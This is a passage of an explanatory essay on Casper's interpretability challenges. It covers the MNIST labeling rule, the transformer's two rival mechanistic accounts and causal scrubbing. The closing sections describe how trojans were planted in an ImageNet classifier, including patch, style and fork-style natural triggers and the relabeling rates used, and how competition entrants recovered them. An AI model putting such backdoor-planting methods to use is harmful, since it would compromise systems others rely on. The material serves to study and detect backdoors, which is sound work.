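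A commenter there objected to that last remark, arguing that toy problems are open to more people, are easier to iterate on, and isolate one part of a difficulty so that researchers can make progress in a single step. The commenter added that they suit new methods that don't yet work well enough to justify serious resources, and that the field can discard whatever fails to scale. Casper replied by pointing to the earlier critique that toy problems were partly to blame for a relatively unproductive field. That doesn't really answer the objection, because the commenter had already granted that toy problems shouldn't be the only kind.

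Casper gave a better answer in another exchange, with a commenter who noted that toy problems in science have often led to theories that solve real ones. Casper didn't dispute this, but replied that toy problems may be tractable because, unlike real ones, they have solutions a human can guess. If so, practice on them may not lead to progress on harder problems. Casper also argued that if toy work leads to useful tools, those tools should eventually start to appear, and saw no clear trend toward them after about six years of circuits research.

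Part of the field has since moved toward Casper's position. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, with proxy tasks to measure progress. A commenter on that piece defended exploration with a deliberately provocative argument that hardly anyone could have explained in advance how the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's or Darwin's, would change the world. That is true, but people remember Newton and forget the research programs that went nowhere. The argument supports doing some exploratory work but doesn't settle how much, which is what Casper was disputing.

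Toy puzzles are still being published in 2026. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers a new small network to reverse-engineer in most months, each with a starter notebook. The networks are trained on tasks like counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten.

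## The image classifier: the labeling rule was recovered

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked on both challenges at the Alignment Jam hackathon and published their answer for the image network on May 9, 2023. Casper's rule compares each image with one handwritten 1, which he had given out as a hint. Images very close to it or very far from it get label 1, and those in between get label 0. The pair recovered this rule in a slightly different form and showed which neurons the network uses to apply it.

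Two convolutional layers reduce each image to 400 numbers. The next layer turns these into 200, and the last layer turns the 200 into two scores, one for each label. The network picks the label with the higher score. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn focused on the layer of 200 neurons, one simple step before the output. For each score, the last layer multiplies each neuron's activation (the number it produces for a given image) by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the weights show how much each neuron's activation raises or lowers each label's score.

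### A V in the activations

To summarize the activity of 200 neurons, the pair used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Two directions accounted for roughly 90% of the variation. When they plotted every image along those two directions, the points formed a V. The images the network labeled 0 sat near the corner, and the ones it labeled 1 lay along the two arms. The network seemed to have two separate ways of producing a 1.

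They then tried feature visualization. The images generated for the two arms as a whole weren't very clear, but those for single neurons were much clearer. Most of these showed either a shape like a handwritten 1, with some stripes, or a rough negative of it. Neurons that produced the first type moved an input image along the right arm of the V, and neurons that produced the second moved it along the left.

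Every neuron that mattered pushed toward label 1, which was surprising because a network normally has some neurons that push toward each label. This suggested that label 0 was the default for any image that activated neither group of neurons.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then plotted the picture Casper had given as a hint and found it at the very end of the right arm. They looked up the image at the end of the left arm, but it was a handwritten 0 and didn't help. Eventually they inverted the hint, swapping its light and dark pixels, and the result lined up with the left arm. They could not have found this picture by searching MNIST, because the dataset contains no inverted digits.

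In their final account, 48 of the 200 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect the inverted "anti-1", and the other 121 do nothing useful. If either group of detectors is active enough, the network outputs 1.

### Two ways to write the rule

That explains the network's method but doesn't yet give a program for the labels. Through trial and error, the pair looked for a formula that separated the two labels cleanly and tracked an image's position on the V. The best one subtracts 0.5 from each pixel of the reference picture, then takes the dot product with the image, which means multiplying matching pixels and adding up the results. An image gets label 0 if the total lies between -17,305 and -7,762, and label 1 otherwise. Of the 60,000 images, about 29,000 fall inside this range, 17,000 above it and 14,000 below it.

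Casper had written the rule differently. His program measured the L1 distance between each image and the reference, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. It assigned label 1 to small and large distances and label 0 to medium ones.

The two versions nearly agree, and a little algebra shows why. Let x be a pixel of the image and c the matching pixel of the reference, both running from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink), and suppose for now that the reference is pure black and white. Where c is 0, the difference between the pixels is x. Where c is 1, it is 1 - x. Both cases fit the expression c + x - 2xc, and adding this up over all the pixels gives:

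distance = sum(c) - 2 × sum(x(c - 0.5))

The first term is the same for every image because it depends only on the reference. The second is -2 times the solvers' score. So the distance falls linearly as the score rises, and a middle band of distances corresponds to a middle band of scores.

The match is approximate because real MNIST digits have grey pixels around the edges of the strokes. If both pixels are half grey, for example, the true difference is 0 but the expression gives 0.5. The expression is exact when either pixel is fully black or fully white, so errors arise only where grey edges overlap.

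The thresholds apply to images whose pixels run from 0 to 255, while the reference still runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the score is the amount of ink on the reference's strokes minus half of all the ink in the image.

| Total ink | Ink on the reference's strokes | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 2,000 | -11,000 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 8,000 | -5,000 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 1,000 | -19,000 | 1 |
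| 15,000 | 0 | -7,500 | 1 |

The first two images have the same amount of ink in different positions. The third is a heavy digit that almost entirely misses the reference's strokes, so it counts as an anti-1. The last is a faint digit that misses the strokes completely and still gets label 1, because half of its ink isn't enough to bring the score down into the band. "Similar to a 1" is therefore a loose description of the upper group, since any digit with less than about 15,500 units of ink belongs to it, whatever its shape.

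The formula gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of images. That is about as high as anyone could expect, since the network matched Casper's true labels on only 95.58% of the test images. For the same reason, the pair couldn't tell from this figure whether they had found the exact rule or one close to it, and they had no access to the true labels. Casper confirmed the answer after they sent him a preview.

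### Silencing the detectors

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then tested the mechanism with ablation, first setting the detectors to zero. They expected the network to stop finding 1s and anti-1s, but zeroing the anti-1 detectors made it give almost every image label 1. When these neurons detect nothing, their activation is below zero, so setting it to zero raises it and has the same effect as a detection.

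They fixed this by setting each neuron to its lowest value in the dataset, which their plots had shown to be its level when it detects nothing. The results now matched the explanation closely. For images on the anti-1 side, silencing the anti-1 detectors cut agreement with the original labels to about 50%, while silencing the 1 detectors did almost nothing. The pattern was reversed for images on the 1 side. A fall to 50% is consistent with random guessing, but also with the network answering 0 every time, since about half of the images on each side were originally labeled 0.

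Replacing activations with zero is a problem in other networks too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that zero has no special meaning as an activation and recommend using values from other inputs instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, still uses zero for its main experiments, though it calls the value arbitrary and repeats the experiments with average activations as a check. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among several choices that can change an experiment's result and that researchers often leave unstated. The minimum worked for Casper's network because the pair had already seen what it meant there, but in another network it could be just as misleading as zero.

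### Causal scrubbing

The last and most demanding test used a method from *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in December 2022. The method tests an explanation by making every change inside the network that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. Redwood Research illustrated this with an imaginary network that takes three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. The third number and another part, C, don't matter.

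Suppose the network is processing the numbers 5, 6 and 7. If the explanation is right, a researcher can replace A's activation with the one it had for 8, 0 and 4, since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Nothing else about the first number should matter. C supposedly has no influence, so its activation can come from any input.

Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once, working backward from the output. For each part that matters, it picks a random input that the explanation treats as equivalent, then repeats the process with new random inputs for whatever feeds into that part. In one of Redwood Research's own tests, a single run combined activations from up to 51 different inputs. The researcher averages over many runs and compares the result with the untouched network. If the explanation has missed something important, the swaps will scramble it and performance will fall.

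Replacing activations this way avoids the problem with zero, because the part produces each replacement value on some input. The swap removes only the connection between the part's value and the network's current input.

A score from this test means little unless you know how much the explanation claims. The explanation that everything matters permits no swaps, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything. When Redwood Research tested explanations of a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced, one with two claims preserved 88% of performance, and adding a third, more detailed claim lowered that to 72%.

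For Casper's network, the explanation made a definite prediction about each of the 200 neurons. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced the activations of the 121 useless neurons with activations from random images. If an image's score was too low for the 1 detectors to respond, they replaced those detectors' activations with ones from any other image whose score was also too low. If the score was high enough, they used activations from an image with nearly the same score. They treated the anti-1 detectors the same way, with high and low reversed.

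The original method allows a swap only when two inputs have exactly the same value for the feature in question, so allowing nearly equal values is a departure from it. Redwood Research acknowledged that the strict rule is awkward for features that vary continuously, as the similarity score does. The pair tried tolerances from 0.01% to 10%. With all the swaps in place, the network kept 93% to 94% of its original labels, and fell below 93% only at tolerances above 1%.

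This is a strong result, though the percentage slightly overstates it. The two labels are about equally common, so random answers would preserve around half of them. If 50% counts as zero, 93% to 94% becomes 86% to 88%. The pair noted that about 6% of the network's behavior didn't fit their explanation.

The test also cannot separate two properties that rise and fall together in the data, so it could not show whether the detectors follow the dot product or the L1 distance. The account of the network's arithmetic is incomplete because it begins at the 200-neuron layer. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out what those neurons respond to and how the output depends on them, but not how the two convolutional layers turn pixels into a similarity score.

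### How much of a win

Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and thought the causal scrubbing was its most compelling evidence. He had not chosen the network for being easy to explain, yet it had learned a coherent method that people could describe in a sentence or two. The solution also counts in favor of feature visualization, which Casper had wanted to see tested on a task. The pair named it and principal component analysis as their most useful tools.

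The main reservation is that the hint let one person find the rule without studying the network's internals, so recovering the rule is weak evidence for mechanistic interpretability on its own. The evidence about the neurons is much stronger, because nobody could identify the two groups of detectors, or predict what silencing each one would do, just by guessing the rule.

Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint, and their results support this. The reference is an ordinary MNIST image that was the farthest point on the right arm of the V. They looked up the image at the end of the left arm as a routine step, so they would very likely have looked up this one too.

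The solution took a lot of skilled work for a network with 79 useful neurons of only two kinds. The pair, who described themselves as "two somewhat experienced researchers", needed about 24 working hours to get the basic answer to each challenge. Heimersheim then spent a couple more days on the interventions, the causal scrubbing and the write-up. Others had got stuck, and Casper had expected the problems to last longer than they did.

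The labeling rule may also have made this network unusually easy to interpret. Anthropic's researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that a digit classifier with no hidden layer is fairly simple to analyze, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. When they added a hidden layer, its neurons seemed inscrutable. Casper's network also had hidden layers, but its labels depended on resemblance to a single picture, so a useful neuron only had to respond to that picture or its negative. A digit classifier can't rely on one picture this way because it must tell ten digits apart.

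## The transformer: a mechanism was found, the program was not

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn answered the transformer challenge in late May 2023, a few weeks after the image one. They submitted an explanation of how the network reaches most of its answers, but not Casper's labeling function, which they argued would be intractable to find because the network had never learned it. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". Later that year someone else studied the same network and gave a different explanation that scored about as well.

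### The function Casper hid

The function, which Casper published afterward, takes two whole numbers, x and y, and keeps a running total that starts at zero:

- Add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
- Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
- Raise x to the power 1.5, drop the fraction, take the remainder after dividing by 8, and subtract 5. Add the result, which lies between -5 and 2.
- Add 5.5 if the total is now below -3 and y is less than 133 - x.

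The label is 0 if the final total is negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 30, the label changes between y = 20 and y = 21:

| Step | y = 20 | y = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Is 900 less than 200√y? | No (894): 0 | Yes (917): +3 |
| Is y² less than 3,286? | Yes: -2 | Yes: -2 |
| 164 leaves remainder 4, minus 5 | -1 | -1 |
| Is the total below -3? | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Final total | -3 | 0 |
| Label | 0 | 1 |

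At y = 20, the total just misses the last rule. A total of -4 would have become 1.5, and the label would have been 1.

On a map with a row for each x and a column for each y, the two square-root rules produce curved boundaries. The remainder rule depends only on x, so it affects whole rows and produces irregular horizontal stripes.

No one could recover this exact program from any amount of data. The total is always a whole number before the last rule, so adding 5.5 gives the same labels as adding 5 or 5.9. Many programs fit all 12,769 labels, and an entrant could at best find one of them.

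The network receives x and y as arbitrary symbols, not quantities, so at the start of training it has no information that 20 comes just before 21. It can store a separate entry for each number, which makes the remainder rule much easier than it looks. If it can store what kind of row 30 is, for example, it doesn't have to calculate any powers or remainders, and it had about 56 training pairs from that row to learn from.

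### Two filters and an AND

A transformer's attention step moves information from the inputs to the output position, in proportions that can depend on the input. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced those proportions with their averages over all the pairs, and the network still gave the same answer 92.9% of the time. They concluded that attention was doing little of interest, and mostly studied the simpler network with fixed proportions.

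In that version, the network's activity after the attention step is just a contribution from x plus a contribution from y. Principal component analysis showed that two directions in this activity already separated the labels almost completely. Each direction works as a filter, which adds a stored score for x to a stored score for y and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. The network outputs 1 only if both filters pass:

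label = 1 if a(x) + b(y) > s and c(x) + d(y) > t

Here a, b, c and d are four lists with one number for each possible input, about 450 numbers in all, and s and t are the thresholds. The layer of neurons that follows does little more than compute the AND. When the two researchers read the two directions from the intact network, with attention working normally, this rule matched the network's answer for 97.4% of input pairs.

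They then applied causal scrubbing, the swapping test they had used on the image network. They replaced the activity in the other 126 directions with activity from random pairs, and swapped each filter's value for any other on the same side of its threshold. Where one filter had failed, they also let the other change freely, since the AND gives 0 either way. With all these swaps in place, the network labeled 94.1% of pairs correctly, against 98.6% for the intact network. (Their write-up elsewhere describes the yardstick as the intact network's own answers, which would make the loss 5.9 points instead of 4.5.)

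The 98.6% is consistent with Casper's 97.27%, which covers only the held-out half of the pairs. If the network got every pair in the training half right, as Casper assumed, its accuracy over all the pairs is 98.6%.

Casper thought the solution was thorough and saw little room for improvement, though Casper could have rejected the entry for not giving a program for the labeling function. One of the main points of the challenge was to show how hard that program is to find. The only thing Casper found missing was an explanation of why the network makes mistakes only near the curved boundaries when it had learned the stripes so well.

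The separate entries suggest an answer. Dozens of training pairs in row 30 show what kind of row it is, but only the few nearest the boundary show exactly where the label changes. If the training data left out both (30, 20) and (30, 21), the network could not learn from the rest of the row which side of the boundary they fall on.

### A rival account

The LessWrong user RGRGRG disagreed that the network had no coherent algorithm, and proposed another explanation in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. RGRGRG first noted that every row of Casper's map follows one of six patterns. A row can be all 1s or all 0s, switch once in either direction, or switch twice and end as it began. Row 30, for example, switches once, from 0 to 1, at a cutoff of 20.5. The patterns and cutoffs for all 113 rows are enough to reproduce the function exactly.

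According to RGRGRG, the network approximates this with four main kinds of neuron. One pushes a whole row toward 1, another pushes the right part of a row toward 1, and the other two push the left or right part toward 0. Row 30 needs a push toward 0 on the left and a push toward 1 on the right.

To test this, RGRGRG kept one neuron of each kind and silenced the other 1,020, along with the signals that bypass this layer. The four neurons together matched the network's answer for 98.7% of pairs. This result alone does not settle the question, because RGRGRG picked the four deliberately from about 45 billion possible combinations. More reassuringly, when RGRGRG sorted all the neurons with a strong effect, nearly all of them fell into the same four families, with a small fifth group left over.

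RGRGRG also found that averaging all eight attention heads, which work in parallel, gave the 92.9% agreement that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had reported. Letting head 2 work normally raised agreement to 97.1%, and letting both heads 2 and 4 work normally raised it to 98.9%. So these two heads account for most of the disagreement that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had attributed to noise.

A simple classifier trained on the activity after attention could recover x every time but y only 78% of the time. RGRGRG interprets this to mean that attention passes on x in full and y only roughly, so the network has the right pattern for each row but not the exact cutoffs. The mistakes fit this well, since the network makes none in rows with a single label, some in rows with one switch, and more in rows with two.

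As a further check, RGRGRG set a transformer's weights by hand, using a similar mechanism, so that it reproduced Casper's function perfectly. This shows that a transformer can work this way, but not that the trained one does. RGRGRG acknowledged this and was not certain that the explanation was even partly correct. Hindsight may also have influenced the explanation, because RGRGRG already had Casper's function and used its boundaries to decide which points to highlight in the plots.

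Casper found the case for this structure compelling and thought it came closer to explaining the mistakes near the curves. Casper also thought the difference between the two accounts was an interesting case study for the field.

If b(y) rises steadily from left to right and d(y) falls, one filter sets a left cutoff in each row and the other sets a right cutoff, and the AND leaves a single block of 1s between them. That covers five of the six patterns. The exception is a row with 1s at both ends, such as row 38, where the label is 0 only from y = 53 to y = 60. For the other five patterns, the filters and the row-painting neurons are the same computation described at two successive points in the network.

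The two accounts conflict over attention. RGRGRG reasoned that if the new account is right and the old one wrong, causal scrubbing must have failed as a test. But Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began their scrubbing after the attention step, so it did not test their view that attention was mostly noise.

### Interpolation or a program

Casper thought that researchers who pick convenient tasks come to believe that networks do program induction, meaning that they learn compact general rules. This network seemed to interpolate instead, labeling new points by their closeness to ones it had memorized. If that is normal, a researcher could understand a network very well and still learn little about the subject it was trained on. That would weaken the case for "microscope AI", the idea of training a network on some part of the world and then studying the network to learn about it.

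Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see this as a loss, because their aim was to work out what the model was doing. Casper's function agrees with the network on 98.6% of pairs, while their two-filter rule agrees on 97.4%, so knowing the true labeling function would improve their predictions of the network's behavior slightly, though they had expected it wouldn't. The mechanism makes it possible to predict what happens when someone interferes with the network's insides. Their reply doesn't answer the point about microscope AI, since 450 fitted numbers would disappoint anyone hoping to discover Casper's rule.

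RGRGRG later suggested that both descriptions could be true, with the network following a coherent procedure for coloring rows but finding the cutoffs by interpolation. This probably fits the evidence best. If so, a researcher could have learned from the network that the labels come in stripes with smooth boundaries, without learning the formula.

Casper claimed more broadly that networks outside the laboratory generally don't do program induction, so attempts to understand them thoroughly should make very limited progress. Casper cited the difficulties of mechanistic interpretability itself as evidence, though weak interpretability methods would explain those equally well. Casper also cited a theory in which very wide networks behave like methods that predict from similarity to training examples.

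One small network is weak evidence for this argument, partly because the result may depend on when in training someone examines it. Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) argues the opposite, that deep learning succeeds by finding something like simple programs. Its main example is modular addition, the task that Nanda and colleagues studied. The network first memorized its training pairs and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, it suddenly began getting the unseen pairs right, as a method based on trigonometry formed in its weights. Furman presents the general claim as a hypothesis and accepts that such cases don't show that deep learning always works this way.

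*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also found that whether a small transformer memorizes or generalizes depends on how long it trains and how varied its data are. RGRGRG had proposed training Casper's network for longer, or on all the pairs, to see whether its stored scores became smoother. But Casper's function, with its arbitrary constants, may lack the kind of neat solution that a network can find for modular addition.

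*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) gives a clear counterexample to the strongest version of the interpolation view. Gray trained small transformers on rows of cells that switch on or off according to whether an odd number of cells in a group of three are on, and hid the correct output for one of the eight possible groups. Changing any single cell reverses the output, so the groups most similar to the hidden one all have the opposite output, and Gray proved that standard similarity-based methods must get it wrong. The transformers could still infer the output from the errors that a wrong guess caused several steps later. They succeeded in 8 of 80 short runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on the cases that had failed at first. Transformers can therefore go beyond interpolation, but this does not refute Casper's claim, which was about what they usually do.

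*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four larger language models, including Llama 3 8B, do simple arithmetic. It found something between a general algorithm and a memorized table, a "bag of heuristics" spread across many neurons. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. RGRGRG's row-painting neurons work similarly. Each is easy to describe and roughly right, and the answer comes from adding them up. This supports Casper's doubts about neat programs, but it also shows that researchers can explain a good deal about a network that doesn't have one.

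A program can be extracted from a network automatically in favorable cases. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a system that turns a trained recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, into Python code. It solved 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark included only tasks on which the network reached 100% accuracy, so it would have excluded a network like Casper's.

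A puzzle that the trading firm Jane Street published in February 2025 shows what it is like to search for a program in a network that definitely contains one. Its designers set the weights by hand so that the network computed MD5, a standard function that scrambles text into a 16-byte code, and compared the result with a stored code. One solver, a student named Alex, saw from the whole-number weights that nobody had trained the network, and worked out the comparison from the last two layers. Alex then spent days simplifying the rest, from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 and then further, but the core was still too complex for automated solvers. The breakthrough came when Alex considered what a puzzle designer would have chosen, guessed that 32 repeating blocks belonged to a hash function, and tried common ones until MD5 matched. Alex also traced a bug in the network, but found the final answer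 by trying pairs of English words. The weights helped a lot, but reasoning about the designer's choices produced the decisive hypothesis, and that isn't possible with a network that learned its own method, because nobody chose the method.

### When two explanations both score well

High scores don't show that an explanation is the only good one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and enumerated the possible explanations. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the behavior perfectly with the rest of the network removed, which is much the same test RGRGRG applied to the four neurons. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average. They suggest that this may not matter if people only want an explanation for prediction or control, but it matters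 more to someone who wants to know what the network is really doing.

Matching the labels is even weaker evidence. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 recurrent networks that all performed the same task with 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the relevant information contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So RGRGRG's hand-built transformer can't establish how Casper's works. But the paper also showed that interventions can establish narrower claims with a known error rate, and it certified 220 of the 223 claims it tested about circuits in language models. It would make sense to test the claims about Casper's transformer on which the two accounts differ, as RGRGRG did with heads 2 and 4.

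The field has already had a more serious dispute of this kind. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same type of network. A third study later found that both were partly right. Lan and colleagues call for shared guidelines, such as testing an explanation on altered inputs, reporting failures, and running the same method on a randomized network to check that it finds nothing there. The last check would be useful here, because RGRGRG's 98.7% would mean much less if four well-chosen neurons could also match 98% of the answers of a network trained on scrambled labels. However, the paper doesn't show that its guidelines would have resolved the earlier dispute.

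The study that did resolve it, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), used a stricter test. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Trying every input also gives a guarantee, so an explanation passes only if its program is faster. Wherever the explanation is incomplete, the program has to assume the worst case, which weakens the guarantee. The program built from their own explanation ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations, although both had looked credible.

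Both accounts of Casper's transformer would probably have trouble passing this test. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's simplification of attention changes 7.1% of the answers before the filters are applied, and RGRGRG's account gives only rough cutoffs. Few networks of any size would meet a demand for complete understanding. The Alignment Research Center publishes tiny networks as test cases for interpretability, and according to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, the largest one its team more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

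## Trojans in an image network: the benchmark, the competition and later blind tests

Nobody could settle the argument over Casper's transformer by checking a known answer, since Casper knew only the rule behind the labels. An interpretation is much easier to check when the network contains a planted trojan, because whoever planted it knows the trigger and can confirm that the network responds to it.

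Ordinary test data usually won't reveal a trojan's trigger, because a test set only measures how a network handles the kinds of input it contains. A network with a trojan triggered by smileys will pass unless the test images happen to include them. A researcher who finds the trigger without such images has met Casper's test of prediction.

### Twelve trojans and a multiple-choice survey

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark by planting 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They planted four trojans for each of three kinds of trigger and picked the wrong labels at random.

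| Kind of trigger | Example | Wrong label | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: a small picture pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style: the whole photograph takes on another image's texture | Jaguar | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Natural feature: an object that is really in the scene | Fork | Cicada | 30.8% |

They planted the smiley by pasting it into one in every 3,000 training images and changing the label to "bullfrog". For the fork, they used a detector to find images that already had forks in them, about one in 1,500, and relabeled those as "cicada" without altering any pixels. The network learned all 12 trojans in two more passes through the training data, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

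Casper and colleagues first tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. Most did not reliably locate a patch better than a simple edge detector did, even when the patch was in plain view. The project's website notes that one tool stood out, which covers parts of the image and checks how the output changes. But every such tool needs an image that contains the trigger, and someone looking for an unknown trojan may not have one.

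Feature synthesis avoids this problem. It generates images or patches from scratch that strongly activate a chosen output, so a researcher can generate images for "cicada" and check whether they contain forks. Casper and colleagues tested nine methods, two of them new. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, uses synthetic patches to find real pictures that affect the network in a similar way. Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best by the method's own measure.

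They then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw all of them. For each trojan, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5%. The best result was 49%. If participants guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize a trigger, they recognized about 42% of the triggers. The group that saw all the images did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

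No method revealed the four style triggers. If people did no better than chance on those, their 49% average across all twelve trojans implies about 67% on the other eight.

Feature visualization was less helpful when it targeted neurons inside the network than when it targeted the output neuron for a class, which is an awkward finding for research on individual neurons. To choose the inner neurons, Casper and colleagues ran validation images through the network and doubled the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer in turn. They kept the ten that most increased the output for the target class when doubled. They think these neurons helped less because several neurons usually act together to recognize a trigger, and because many of the ones they visualized had little to do with the trigger.

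That is plausible, but the selection procedure may be partly responsible. A neuron that responds mainly to smileys will be nearly inactive on ordinary validation images, so doubling its activation will have almost no effect. The procedure would therefore favor neurons that respond to real bullfrogs. The result is stronger evidence against this way of choosing inner neurons than against studying them at all.

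### Four secret triggers

Casper had announced in June 2023 that more challenges would follow. The next one opened on September 22 as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and ran until March 22, 2024. It had two parts, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. The first offered $4,000 for the best new method that could beat 49% on the 12 disclosed trojans in the same kind of survey, with 100 respondents. In the second, entrants could use any means to identify the triggers of four more trojans in the same network, which Casper and colleagues had kept secret. They had one guess for each trojan, and everyone who named a trigger correctly would share $1,000.

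The entrants knew that the secret triggers were natural features and which wrong label each one produced. Someone checking a suspicious network would know neither of these things, nor whether it contained a trojan.

Five entries guessed the secret triggers. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, list the guesses:

| Entry | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag | Score |
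|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct trigger* | *Spoon* | *Carrot* | *Chair* | *Potted plant* | |
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

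Yun and colleagues also set a new record on the 12 disclosed trojans. Moore and colleagues came second in that part, Nicolson third, and Tagade and Rumbelow fourth.

Two of Nguyen's wrong guesses suggest that the task is hard because a class's natural associations can be mistaken for its trojan. Boxing gloves go with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so Nguyen's method (SNAFUE) had probably found things the network associates with those classes for good reasons. When Tagade and Rumbelow generated images that maximized a class's output, the class's strong natural features also tended to obscure the trojan. They changed the objective, but the tendency was still visible in their results.

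Both entries that found all four triggers filtered out these legitimate associations by comparing the trojaned network with a clean one.

Angus Nicolson's method measures how strongly a word pushes the network toward a label. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, explain the steps. CLIP, a separate model, turns both text and pictures into lists of numbers, and gives the word "carrot" a list similar to that of a picture of a carrot. Nicolson trained a simple linear conversion from CLIP's numbers to the activations in the last hidden layer of the network under study. Putting the word "carrot" through CLIP and then through this conversion gives a list of activations, v, that stands for carrots, without anyone collecting pictures of them. The network calculates its score for "drum" by multiplying each activation in that layer by a weight and adding up the results. If w is the list of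 weights for "drum", then:

sensitivity of "drum" to "carrot" = w · v

Nicolson calculated this sensitivity for a long list of words in both the trojaned network and an ordinary ImageNet network, then ranked the words by the difference. Subtracting filters out associations that both networks share. Suppose that "boxing gloves" scores 9 for "punching bag" in both networks, while "potted plant" scores 5 in the trojaned network and 1 in the ordinary one (these numbers are invented). "Boxing gloves" ranks first by sensitivity alone, but "potted plant" ranks first by difference, with 4 against 0. A language model supplied the words, so the automatic version can miss a trigger that isn't on the list, although a person can quickly test any other word.

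Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to produce triggers. The generator makes a patch, a program pastes it into a photograph, and the trojaned network classifies the result. Training adjusts the generator to make the target label more likely. It also penalizes patches that resemble the target, because otherwise the easiest way to get the label "drum" would be to generate a picture of a drum.

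A network that has learned to label spoons as lawn mowers may also begin to confuse lawn mowers with things that look like spoons, such as ladles. Yun and colleagues could detect this side effect of the trojan by comparing the network's outputs with the clean network's. For natural-feature triggers, they checked whether the trojaned network assigned a generated patch to one of the confused classes. They could also train the generator several times and keep the most effective patches.

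### What the winners had going for them

Neither of these methods reverse-engineers a circuit. Yun and colleagues mostly worked with the network's inputs and outputs. Nicolson's method uses the network's weights and internal activations, but it doesn't explain how the network recognizes a carrot. Unlike the February challenges, this competition didn't require an explanation of the mechanism, so its results are evidence for interpretability tools in a broad sense but provide little evidence about mechanistic interpretability.

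Having a clean network for comparison was a major advantage. Anyone can download an ordinary ImageNet classifier, but an auditor who suspects a company's own model may have nothing similar to compare it with. Comparison also worked well in the auditing games with image networks in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025). Methods based on adversarial attacks (inputs designed to cause errors) gave the correct answer every time, though they too relied on hints.

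Natural-feature triggers also weaken the argument that test data can't reveal a trojan, because some ordinary photographs contain forks. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50,000 images. If forks are as common there as they were among the relabeled training images, about 33 of the photographs contain one, and the network would label roughly ten of those as cicadas. Someone who looked through all the photographs the network wrongly labels "cicada" would have a fair chance of noticing the forks. None of the featured entries worked this way. It would have been a useful baseline, since Casper's own complaint about synthetic images was that real ones often work better.

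Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that planted trojans may be much easier to find than real faults, because planting one tends to create a strong association between trigger and response. The concern applies most to the patches and styles, nearly all of which worked more than 90% of the time. The secret triggers were much weaker. The chair, for example, produced "coho salmon" only 17.6% of the time, yet four of the five entries found it.

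They also noted that the results depend on 12 trojans and one multiple-choice format, so a tool that fails might still be valuable. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues called the test a "basic sanity check" and said it remained hard to help people diagnose trojans reliably. They were more positive about patch and natural-feature triggers, since several methods had by then helped people find all the disclosed ones, but style triggers were still hard to find.

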